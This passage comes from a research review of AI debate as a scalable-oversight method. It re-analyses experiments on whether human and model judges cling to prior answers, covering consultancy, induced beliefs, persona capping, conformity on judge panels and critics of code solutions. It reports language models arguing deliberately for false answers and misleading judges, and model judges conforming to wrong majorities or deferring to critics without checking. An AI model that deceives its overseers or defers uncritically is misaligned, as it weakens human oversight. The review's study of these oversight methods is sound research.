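That ratio depends on the materials, since the effect of quality would have been larger if the bad arguments had been worse. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 152 people, in which the gap between the effects of agreement and quality was much smaller. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement with a claim raised an argument's rating by about 1.95 points on a six-point scale, while replacing an appeal to authority with a good argument raised it by 1.45. Agreement also raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so people with strong opinions could still tell them apart.

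Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment gives the clearest evidence that people were reacting to the conclusion. It included self-contradictory arguments whose left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and reached opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning. It is hard to attribute this to one version having more credible evidence.

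Edwards and Smith (1996) suggest that this happens because people automatically search their memory for relevant material when they read an argument, and an argument they disagree with brings up counter-evidence. Using that counter-evidence is not necessarily a mistake, since a judge should use what it knows. But if the judge's prior answer is already based on the counter-evidence, marking down the argument for the same reason counts it twice.

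These ratings don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured both ratings and changes of opinion in 124 students. Each student gave opinions on six issues, then read six arguments for a position on one issue, six against a position on another, three of each on a third, and none on the other three. Students again gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with, in both one-sided and mixed sets.

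Yet the students' opinions moved towards whichever side they had read, and on average did not change after a mixed set. Students with extreme opinions tended to become more moderate, but this also happened on issues they had read nothing about, as expected from random error in the first measurement. Beyond that drift, students with weak convictions moved towards the middle after reading, while those with strong convictions did not. Arguments that a student rated highly had more effect, whatever the student's prior opinion.

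So people often rate evidence by whether it supports what they already believe, but they usually still shift their views towards what it supports. A human debate judge who calls the case against their own view weak may well have been influenced by it. These experiments can't show whether the shifts made people more accurate, because most of the questions had no agreed answer.

### Debates about COVID-19

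Rahman and colleagues tested 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, on claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge first decided whether a claim was true and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In 448 debate sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy before answering again. In another 448 sessions, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time.

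Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges.

The two groups also started the debate sessions with almost equal accuracy, at 64.2% and 62.0%. A person's general outlook evidently had little to do with whether they were right about a particular claim. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade masks work less well than surgical ones. The labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" are therefore a poor guide to a judge's prior answer, and sorting the sessions by the judge's first answer is more informative.

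Sorted this way, Rahman and colleagues' percentages imply that judges changed their answer in 117 of the 448 debates, 74 times from wrong to right and 43 times from right to wrong. Of the 134 answers that were wrong at the end, 91 had been wrong at the start. Judges corrected 45% of their initial mistakes after debates and 46% after consultancies, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Its advantage was that judges abandoned 15% of their initially right answers, compared with 31% after consultancies. Most of this difference came from the mainstream judges, who switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The sceptical judges' pattern did not differ reliably between the two.

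The consultancy sessions also test for capitulation, because the consultant sometimes argued for a false answer against a judge who was right. When the consultant opposed the judge's first answer, judges switched 75% of the time if the consultant was correct and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. The gap means that judges had some ability to tell good cases from bad ones, but about half of those who had been right gave up their answer after hearing a single AI system argue against it.

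In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched answers in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. This suggests the opposite of the paper's claim that such disagreement frequently triggered resistance. The judges weren't purely capitulating, because misleading consultants could cite real sources and nobody was there to answer them. In debates, an opponent could answer, which probably explains why judges kept more of their right answers.

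### Confident judges

The best evidence for entrenchment in this experiment comes from the judges' initial confidence. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Rahman and colleagues give for the debate sessions.

| Initial confidence | Right before | Right after | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 46 of 60 (77%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |
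| Moderate (40–70) | 89 of 159 (56%) | 106 of 159 (67%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 35 of 70 (50.0%) |
| Strong (70–100) | 160 of 229 (70%) | 162 of 229 (71%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |

Judges with low confidence corrected 61.5% of their mistakes, while judges with strong confidence corrected 33.3%. Even an unbiased judge needs stronger arguments to give up a confident answer, so this difference alone does not show bias.

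More troublingly, debate barely improved the confident judges' accuracy, which rose from 70% to 71%, while the least confident judges' accuracy rose from 57% to 77%. If the two groups judged claims of similar difficulty, the confident judges would have been more accurate if they had trusted their first answers less.

But the judges may have been overconfident at the start rather than bad at weighing the arguments. They rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, often presumably much more, and were right 70% of the time. A judge who starts out overconfident and then updates perfectly will also keep too many wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare how far the judges' confidence moved with how far the arguments should have moved it. The confidence scale makes this difficult. With only two possible answers, nobody should think the one they picked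 is less than 50% likely to be right, yet in 60 debates judges began with a confidence of 40 or below, so they evidently weren't using the scale to report probabilities.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. The researchers divided the 507 participants among five conditions: consultancy, a debate followed by the same question, a debate followed by a related question, and two in which people discussed the debate afterwards, either with one another or with language models. Each participant judged only one topic and so, unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, could not carry over lessons from an earlier debate. Copies of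 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and the researchers swapped the order in which the two sides' arguments appeared.

Among people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started so low. Its percentages correspond to 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after. Guessing between two options would produce about 46. Some of the first answers were presumably guesses, and a group that has guessed badly will tend to improve when asked again, even without a debate. No group simply answered twice. The debate and consultancy groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

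The two discussion conditions make the result more credible, because their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Their accuracy after reading rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But when all three groups are combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, and the starting point is no longer suspiciously low. Debate probably helped these people, but by closer to ten percentage points than sixteen.

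Carro and colleagues found that, as in the COVID-19 debates, people with less initial confidence gained more than confident ones. The difference was about four percentage points at every confidence cutoff they used, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Confidence after the debate was more informative. Among people who judged alone or went on to a discussion with others, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who then reported a confidence of at least 75.

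## Debates in which model judges answered before and after

Carro and colleagues gave their debates about unfamiliar science to language models as well as people. Each model answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. This is the most direct test so far of how a model judge's prior answer affects its response to a debate.

Each of the ten topics had ten subtopics, and each subtopic had one true and one false statement. For example, one subtopic on supersonic aircraft paired the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that the country paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The debaters had no information about the judge's beliefs. Each debate was shown in both argument orders, for a total of 200 transcripts.

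Eight models acted as judges. Five were commercial models only somewhat weaker than the debaters: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three were much smaller models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

### Judges with their own prior answers

In one set of runs, the judges had no instructions about what to believe. For the commercial models, the percentages in the paper's appendix correspond to these counts:

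| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 162 of 190 (85.3%) | 150 (78.9%) | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 168 of 198 (84.8%) | 179 (90.4%) | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 171 of 198 (86.4%) | 168 (84.8%) | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 184 of 198 (92.9%) | 190 (96.0%) | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 180 of 196 (91.8%) | 179 (91.3%) | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |

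Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points, which could be chance.

The five judges corrected 42 of their 115 initial mistakes and gave up 41 of their 865 right answers, a net gain of one right answer. They did take the arguments into account, since they changed 37% of their wrong answers and only 5% of their right ones. People who judged a single debate in the same study corrected their mistakes at about the same rate, 35%. Human accuracy rose much more than that of the five models, largely because people had many more initial mistakes to correct. This explains much of the contrast in the paper's title, which says that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not.

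The judges still kept 73 wrong answers, which could be a sign of entrenchment. However, they were confident before the debates, mostly with good reason, since each model's average stated confidence was within about three points of its accuracy. Even unbiased judges this confident would switch only for very strong arguments, and nobody knows how many of these debates contained such arguments.

Two features of the data and prompts also weaken these results. The 198 judgments cover about 100 claims, each judged twice, so GPT-5.2's 13 corrections may involve as few as seven claims. The first prompt requested only an answer and a confidence, while the second included an instruction to think step by step before answering. Some judges may therefore have changed their answers because they reasoned for longer, rather than because of the debate.

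All three small models were less accurate after the debates. Llama fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy depended on the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second, which means it chose the side that argued first in about 70% of debates. Gemma was hardly responding to the content of the arguments, so its fall in accuracy doesn't show that it is easily talked out of right answers.

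### Judges with induced beliefs

Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with induced beliefs. They wrote a belief into each judge's standing instructions and told the judge to respond authentically from that perspective. Half of the judges were given a true ("grounded") belief, such as that people have built supersonic aircraft, and the other half a false ("erroneous") one, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges then answered the specific question, and their answers fitted the belief in 87% of cases, averaged over the experiments that used this method.

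With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate widened the accuracy gap between grounded and erroneous judges. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, and erroneous judges' accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy narrowed the gap, with grounded judges falling from 92% to 75% and erroneous judges rising from 11% to 21%.

Biased assimilation would produce this pattern, since a biased judge still moves towards a one-sided case but moves towards the answer it already favoured when it reads both sides. But the effect of debate in these runs was small, and neither group's change was statistically significant.

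Most other judges gave stronger results, but in different directions. GPT-5.2's groups moved much further apart, as grounded judges rose from 86.4% to 99.5% and erroneous ones fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erroneous judges improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%. Gemini 3 Flash's results barely changed.

These figures are not enough to conclude that GPT-5.2 keeps to its prior answers more than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, because a judge with an induced belief could be influenced by either the belief in its instructions or the answer it gave before the debate. In most cases the two agree. The useful cases are those where they conflict, as when a judge with a false general belief nonetheless gave the right answer to the specific question. The next table separates the two kinds of case, again using counts worked out from the paper's percentages.

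| Judge | First answer conflicted with induced belief: changed after debate | First answer fitted induced belief: changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 43 | 21 of 353 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 of 60 | 6 of 336 |
| GPT-4o | 38 of 55 | 46 of 341 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 12 of 382 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 13 | 40 of 383 |
| All five | 151 of 185 (82%) | 125 of 1,795 (7%) |

These judges dropped their first answer 82% of the time when it conflicted with the belief in their instructions, whereas a judge biased towards its first answer would have kept it in both columns. GPT-5.2's erroneous judges, for instance, did worse after the debates mainly because they dropped 28 of the 33 right answers they had started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erroneous judges dropped all seven of their initial right answers, though they also corrected 40 mistakes. So the groups diverged because judges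 changed answers that conflicted with the induced belief to match it, which is almost the opposite of defending a prior answer.

The debates probably helped them do so. One question was about the research of Jacob Hanna, who makes models of embryos from stem cells. The false statement was that he studies genetic disorders in early embryos, and the matching false belief was that embryo models can't be made without sperm and egg, so scientists don't try. A judge with that belief might not see at first which statement it supports. But Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general belief that went with its statement, so the connection would be obvious after the debate.

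A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. The judge read a debate about one subtopic, then answered a question about a different subtopic under the same topic. It had no earlier answer to defend, yet the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4's grounded and erroneous judges moved further apart than in the main experiment. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 88.9% before the debate to 96.5% after, while erroneous judges' accuracy fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. Some of the change may come from the questions themselves, since they differed before and after the debate.

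None of this is necessarily irrational. Someone who is certain that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should reject the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, however well a debater argues for it. Whether the judges should have been that certain depends on how they were meant to treat the belief, and their instructions were confusing on this point.

### Following instructions or defending a belief

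After the debate, the judge received a prompt containing its earlier answer, which it had to take into account. It had to use only this stated belief and the debaters' arguments, and ignore its general knowledge, but it could revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that followed these instructions and started with a false belief would therefore keep giving wrong answers unless the debate was decisive, and would look entrenched even if it had no bias of its own.

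The ban on general knowledge may matter most. The prompt for the first answer did not include it, so an erroneous judge could still answer from what it had learned in training. This may be how GPT-5.2 got 33 questions right despite its false belief. The second prompt told the judge to ignore that knowledge, which left the induced belief as its main basis for an answer. A judge that obeyed would become less accurate even if the debate had no effect. The obvious control is to give judges the second prompt without the debate, but Carro and colleagues do not report doing this.

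Other results also suggest that the judges were playing a role. With no belief in its instructions, GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly before any debate, so it could presumably have answered correctly most of the questions it got wrong as an erroneous judge. In that role it then corrected only 6 of 165 mistakes, compared with 13 of 30 when it judged without an induced belief. GPT-4o's correction rate hardly differed between the two conditions, at 26% and 30%, so the models may also differ in how strictly they keep to a role.

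Showing the judge its earlier answer seems to have mattered less. Judges gave up that answer in 82% of the conflicting cases, even though the prompt had just shown it to them. The prompts printed in the paper for panels of judges omit the earlier answer, and debate generally moved the groups further apart there too.

It is unclear what instructions the judges without an induced belief received, because Carro and colleagues print only one post-debate prompt for single judges. If they used that prompt here too, they told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore its general knowledge on questions it had answered with 85% accuracy using that knowledge. This could explain why Claude's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. In that case, the six-point fall after debate is weak evidence that debate misleads a judge that can use everything it knows.

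The wording also makes debate and consultancy harder to compare. The consultancy prompt did not show the judge its earlier answer, and referred it to the belief in its standing instructions. The judge could also question the consultant, but it only read the debates. Claude changed its mind more readily in consultancy. This could be due to any of these differences, or to half of the sessions offering no argument for the induced belief.

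The judges' stated confidence is some evidence against entrenchment. A judge that had come to see its belief as better supported should have become more confident, but average confidence fell after debate in both groups of all five commercial models, by about 1 to 8 points. GPT-5.2's erroneous judges gave more answers that fitted their false belief after debate, but their confidence in their answers fell from 77 to 75 out of 100.

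Qwen is the clearest exception. When instructed to hold a false belief, it answered 44.7% of questions correctly before the debates and 13.5% after. Its accuracy fell regardless of which side argued first, so argument order can't fully explain the drop. Qwen judges that answered incorrectly also became more confident, from 93.2 to 98.3 in the condition with the strongest induced belief. This is the closest result to the pattern expected from entrenchment, but Qwen's accuracy fell because it abandoned correct answers, as GPT-5.2's did.

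### Inducing a belief without stating it

To separate belief from obedience, a researcher would need to change what a model believes without telling it what to say. Carro and colleagues tried something close to this with the three small models, using a method called persona capping. They first recorded each model's internal activity while it answered questions as a particular character, such as a physicist or someone with a lifelong fear of flying. Subtracting its average activity as an ordinary assistant gave a direction, $v$, that represents the character. Then, while the model was judging, they adjusted its activity $h$ in eight successive layers:

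$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle-\tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activity points in the character's direction. If this falls below the threshold $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$; otherwise the formula changes nothing.

On its own, the method mostly failed to produce the false beliefs. Llama and Qwen judges that were supposed to be erroneous gave the intended wrong answer only 34% and 37% of the time, so they were still right on most questions. Gemma gave it 77% of the time, but the method also lowered the accuracy of its grounded judges before any debate, to 61.5% from the unaltered model's 72.3%. The method may have damaged Gemma's knowledge instead of giving it a new belief.

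With persona capping alone, debate did not push any model's groups apart the way it did with GPT-5.2. Llama and Qwen lost accuracy in both groups, and both of Gemma's groups moved towards the middle or past it, as expected from its preference for the first argument. This is consistent with the separation coming from instructions, but the test is a poor one because two of the models never acquired the false belief and the third mostly ignored the debate.

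### Panels and conformity

Carro and colleagues also put judges with induced beliefs on panels of three or seven, where either the grounded or the erroneous judges had a majority of one. Each judge answered before and after reading the debate. The judges then voted in some panels and discussed the question for three rounds in others.

Each judge on these panels read the debate alone before any discussion, so the panels repeat the main experiment many times. In all seven set-ups, debate made grounded judges more accurate, by 4.0 to 7.9 points, and erroneous judges less accurate, by 1.7 to 12.6 points. Only 4 of the 14 changes were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The set-ups all used the same debates and mostly the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4, although the paper calls them independent replications. The results make it more likely that Claude's small shift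 in the single-judge runs was real, but they don't show that it would occur with other debates or instructions.

The size of the effect also varied with the set-up, more than it should if the judges' beliefs were firmly held. Erroneous judges lost only 1.7 points when asked to vote independently, but at least 6.0 when told that a discussion would follow, although they had not yet heard from any other judge. In a separate experiment where two model judges shared a chat with a person, both groups improved after reading the debate. The erroneous ones rose from 22.1% to 32.6%, though that gain was not statistically significant.

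Discussion then brought the two groups of judges closer together than they had been before the debate. In three-judge panels consisting only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate had raised grounded judges from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered erroneous judges from 10.9% to 3.9%. After discussion, grounded judges fell to 84.7% and erroneous judges rose to 15.3%.

This was mainly conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Half of the panels had an erroneous majority, and in those panels grounded judges often gave in to erroneous colleagues. The reverse happened in the other half. The average scores of the two groups moved closer together, but overall accuracy didn't improve, going from 50.5% to 50.0%.

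It is striking that the judges capitulated by conforming to their colleagues, because they had just moved towards their induced beliefs after reading arguments on both sides. The same model can seem stubborn after a debate and compliant soon afterwards. The discussion prompt told judges to consider their colleagues' perspectives carefully and engage constructively with them, so here too they may have been following instructions.

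Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive than right ones in these discussions. In the three-judge panels of Claude copies, grounded judges in the minority gave up their right answers 25.8% of the time, while erroneous judges in the minority adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. But the difference was not statistically significant, so it would be premature to treat it as evidence against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, especially as the judges were arguing from assigned beliefs.

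The paper also reports that forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a net loss of 19 correct verdicts in 386 panels. However, Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 panels (4.1%). Much of the loss could therefore come from deadlock rather than from judges being persuaded of false answers.

Voting avoids conformity but does not correct a mistake that most judges share. Three-judge panels reached the right verdict 95.5% of the time with a grounded majority and 12.1% of the time with an erroneous one. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence is also risky, because confidence depended more on whether an answer matched the induced belief than on whether it was correct. Matching the belief added about 10 points of confidence, while being correct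 added only 3.5.

Panels that mixed models did better. With seven judges drawn from the five commercial models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and wrong judges in the minority were more likely to adopt the right answer than correct ones were to abandon it. These judges also had demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Mixing models does not always help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied discussions among models of unequal ability and found that accuracy could fall during discussion, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models frequently switched from right answers to wrong ones.

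### Judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about model judges with beliefs. They gave GPT-4o the personas of the people in their COVID-19 experiment, including each person's age, education, politics and answers to 13 questions about the disease, and had it judge debates in the same format. The persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%.

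These scores reflect only final verdicts. Under the paper's prompts, the model judges give a verdict at the end of the debate but not before it. The sample transcripts include an initial answer for each human judge but none for the model judges, although their captions describe "belief change". Without prior answers, the 78.5% could come from judges that switched to the right answer or from judges that would have been right anyway. The experiment shows that personas didn't stop GPT-4o from judging accurately, but it can't show whether the judges were entrenched.

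The personas also probably did not give the model the beliefs of the people it was imitating. After debates, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the corresponding person's 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Judges this accurate would agree about 58% of the time without a persona and 61% with one even if their mistakes were unrelated. Measured by how far agreement exceeded those levels, the persona made the model's verdicts less like the person's.

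The higher accuracy may come from other parts of the persona prompt. Only that version included instructions to treat evidence as verified if it came with both a highlighted point and a source address, and to note any significant claim made without proper evidence. These instructions are useful for judging a debate whatever the judge believes about masks.

GPT-4o judged debates in both studies, with opposite results. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, induced beliefs lowered its accuracy after debate from 84.8% to 60.9%, averaged over true and false beliefs. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, personas raised its accuracy by almost nine points. One reason is that a false belief nearly implied the wrong answer in the first experiment, while the beliefs in the second were only loosely related to the claims, as the results for human judges had shown.

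The instructions also differed. Rahman and colleagues told their persona judges to stay analytical and objective and to determine the truth, but did not tell them to base the verdict on their beliefs or to ignore what they knew. A model that follows instructions would do well under the first kind of instruction and badly under the other two.

The debates also differed in how much new information they could give the judges. The COVID-19 debaters could cite a collection of web pages, both reliable and misleading, which the judge could not read for itself. The science debaters had no sources to consult, and the judges often knew the answer already, so the judges mostly had to decide whether to use that knowledge.

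## Debates in which the judge lacks the information

In most experiments on debate, researchers don't ask the judge for its prior answer. Unlike Carro and colleagues, they usually compare how accurate judges are after a debate with how accurate they are when answering alone, which gives only the net gain.

The net gain depends heavily on where the judge starts. If a judge is right with probability $a$ when it answers alone, and debate corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and overturns a share $h$ of its right ones, then:

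$$\text{gain}=(1-a)\,c-a\,h$$

Suppose debate corrects 60% of a judge's mistakes and overturns 10% of its right answers. A judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 25 points, while one that starts at 90% loses three points, even though both respond to arguments in the same way. The five commercial judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment started at 88% and gained almost nothing. If they had started at 50% and still corrected mistakes and overturned right answers at the rates they did, they would have gained about 16 points. A small gain for a knowledgeable judge is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment.

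### Stories the judge could not read

The best-known gains come from experiments in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and three rounds of argument. A simple program checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones.

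| Judge | Answering alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%, so debate corrected at least 54% of their mistakes. It could have corrected all of them if it also overturned half of their right answers. But a judge that scores 48% with two options is guessing, so there is little point in tracking its first answers. The human judges' answers with and without debate can't be matched, because the people who answered without a debate had different questions.

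Khan and colleagues chose obscure stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges would have no prior knowledge of them. Among the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that intuition or prior beliefs had misled the judge in only 5%, while the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67%. The 5% figure is weak evidence that prior beliefs rarely mislead judges, since these judges, like those of Michael and colleagues, had little reason to favour either answer.

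Much of the gain also seems to come from the quotations. Model judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worse with arguments alone. Debate helped largely by giving the judge parts of a text it lacked, which is easier than persuading it to give up an answer.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how far debate's gains depend on hiding text from the judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets before four judges: itself, the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except Gemma did better with debate than alone. All four did better still when they read the article themselves.

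On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better after debate (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

### Does the judge need to be ignorant?

Khan and colleagues had already found the same problem when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat the best simpler method on only one of ten benchmarks. They suggest that a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, while one that knows something about the question can ignore them and use its own knowledge.

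On this explanation, a judge that starts near 50% has no prior answer to favour, and any sound argument can move it towards the truth. A judge that starts out confident needs stronger arguments to switch answers, even if it is unbiased, and entrenchment would increase this difference.

Some of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' other results fit this. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. The researchers suspect that weaker judges then follow their own reasoning and disregard possibly better reasoning from the debaters. They also examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge may have failed to follow the objection rather than refused to accept it. Kenton,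 Siegel and colleagues also suggest a more mundane reason for the poor results: developers tune models to answer questions and seldom to judge debates.

Khan and colleagues found that debate helped on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. This result fits poorly with the explanation that judges defend their prior answers, because debate should then have helped least on TruthfulQA.

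A large gap in general ability between the debaters and a weaker judge, a rival explanation for why debate helps, seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Debates about stories hidden from the judge produced large gains even when the judge was as capable as the debaters. In debates between copies of GPT-4 with no hidden text, Khan and colleagues found no improvement for the weaker Claude 2 as judge. Gemma, the least capable judge in the 2024 experiments, gained nothing even from debates about hidden articles.

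A very wide gap between judge and debaters may make debate harder to use. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. With one pair of models, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate after the collaborative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate after debate. The paper attributes this to weak judges finding an agreed answer easier to check than a sophisticated argument between opponents.

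For debate to help an uncertain judge, a debater must also know something the judge doesn't. Khan and colleagues tried debate on graduate-level science questions that GPT-4 answered correctly less than 40% of the time, and it did not help. They suspected that the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

### A critic that knows better

Elasky and colleagues tested a narrower advantage and hid nothing from the judge. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge also assessed each solution without any arguments, which provides a measure of the judge's prior answer.

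Each judge's score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The table shows how the critic's opening statement changed the judge's score and how often the judge accepted each type of solution.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions |
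|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +18.5 | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +17.7 | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +14.0 | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | −1.6 | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | +2.3 | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

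The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't predict how much the judge gains. The gap is about nine points in both the first and fourth rows, but the critic raised the judge's score by 18.5 points in the first and slightly lowered it in the fourth. The first three critics were better than their judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but the last two were not, so their judges had nothing to gain by listening to them.

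Those last two judges also became less careful. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without hearing a critic, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues think debate needs both a better-informed critic and a judge that checks its claims. They can't tell how much each matters, because they tested only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them.

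These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that debate helps only judges with no prior answer. On its own, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted solutions too readily. After the critic's statement, its acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 35 percentage points, so it corrected its verdict on at least 35% of them. Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject correct solutions, and the critic led it to accept many more. Both judges moved against their initial tendency even though they could see the whole problem. However, the published results don't include the judges' confidence, so the judges may have been unsure of the verdicts they changed.

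Elasky and colleagues also showed the first pairing's debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. Without arguments, it scored 80.1, compared with 66.1 for the original judge. After the critic's opening statement, the two scored 84.7 and 84.6. The stronger judge gained less, but there is no sign that it resisted the critic more, because the two final scores were nearly equal. The advantage of full debate over consultancy also shrank, from 14.0 points with the original judge to 3.3 with the stronger one.

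The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to be sceptical of the solution's author and to test the solution themselves. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge's score without arguments rose from 66.1 to 74.6, while its score after the critic's statement stayed at 84.7. Nearly half of the original 18.5-point gain therefore arose because the original prompt lowered the judge's score without arguments.

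The successful judges may also have been deferring to the critic instead of weighing its arguments. Their scores with a critic were within three points of the critic's own score, as they would be if the judges had copied its verdicts. The judges usually wrote out a check of their own, but that check may not have decided the verdict. The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom by objecting to correct ones, so a judge that accepted every objection could have done well. Adding rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of these judges' verdicts.

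### Training against a fixed judge

In the training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge again had all the information the debaters had. It could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself, so it would often have had its own answer. The critic raised the trained model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training with the answer key. These figures measure the model that wrote the solutions, so they are even weaker evidence about changes in the judge's answers than a comparison of verdicts would be.

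A variant with a weakened judge is more informative. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Letting the solution's author reply to the critic now made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate, whereas early tests with the normal judge had found no benefit from this extra round. This fits the idea that a judge without its own answer relies more on the debate. But weakening the judge also widened the gap in ability, which could also explain the result.

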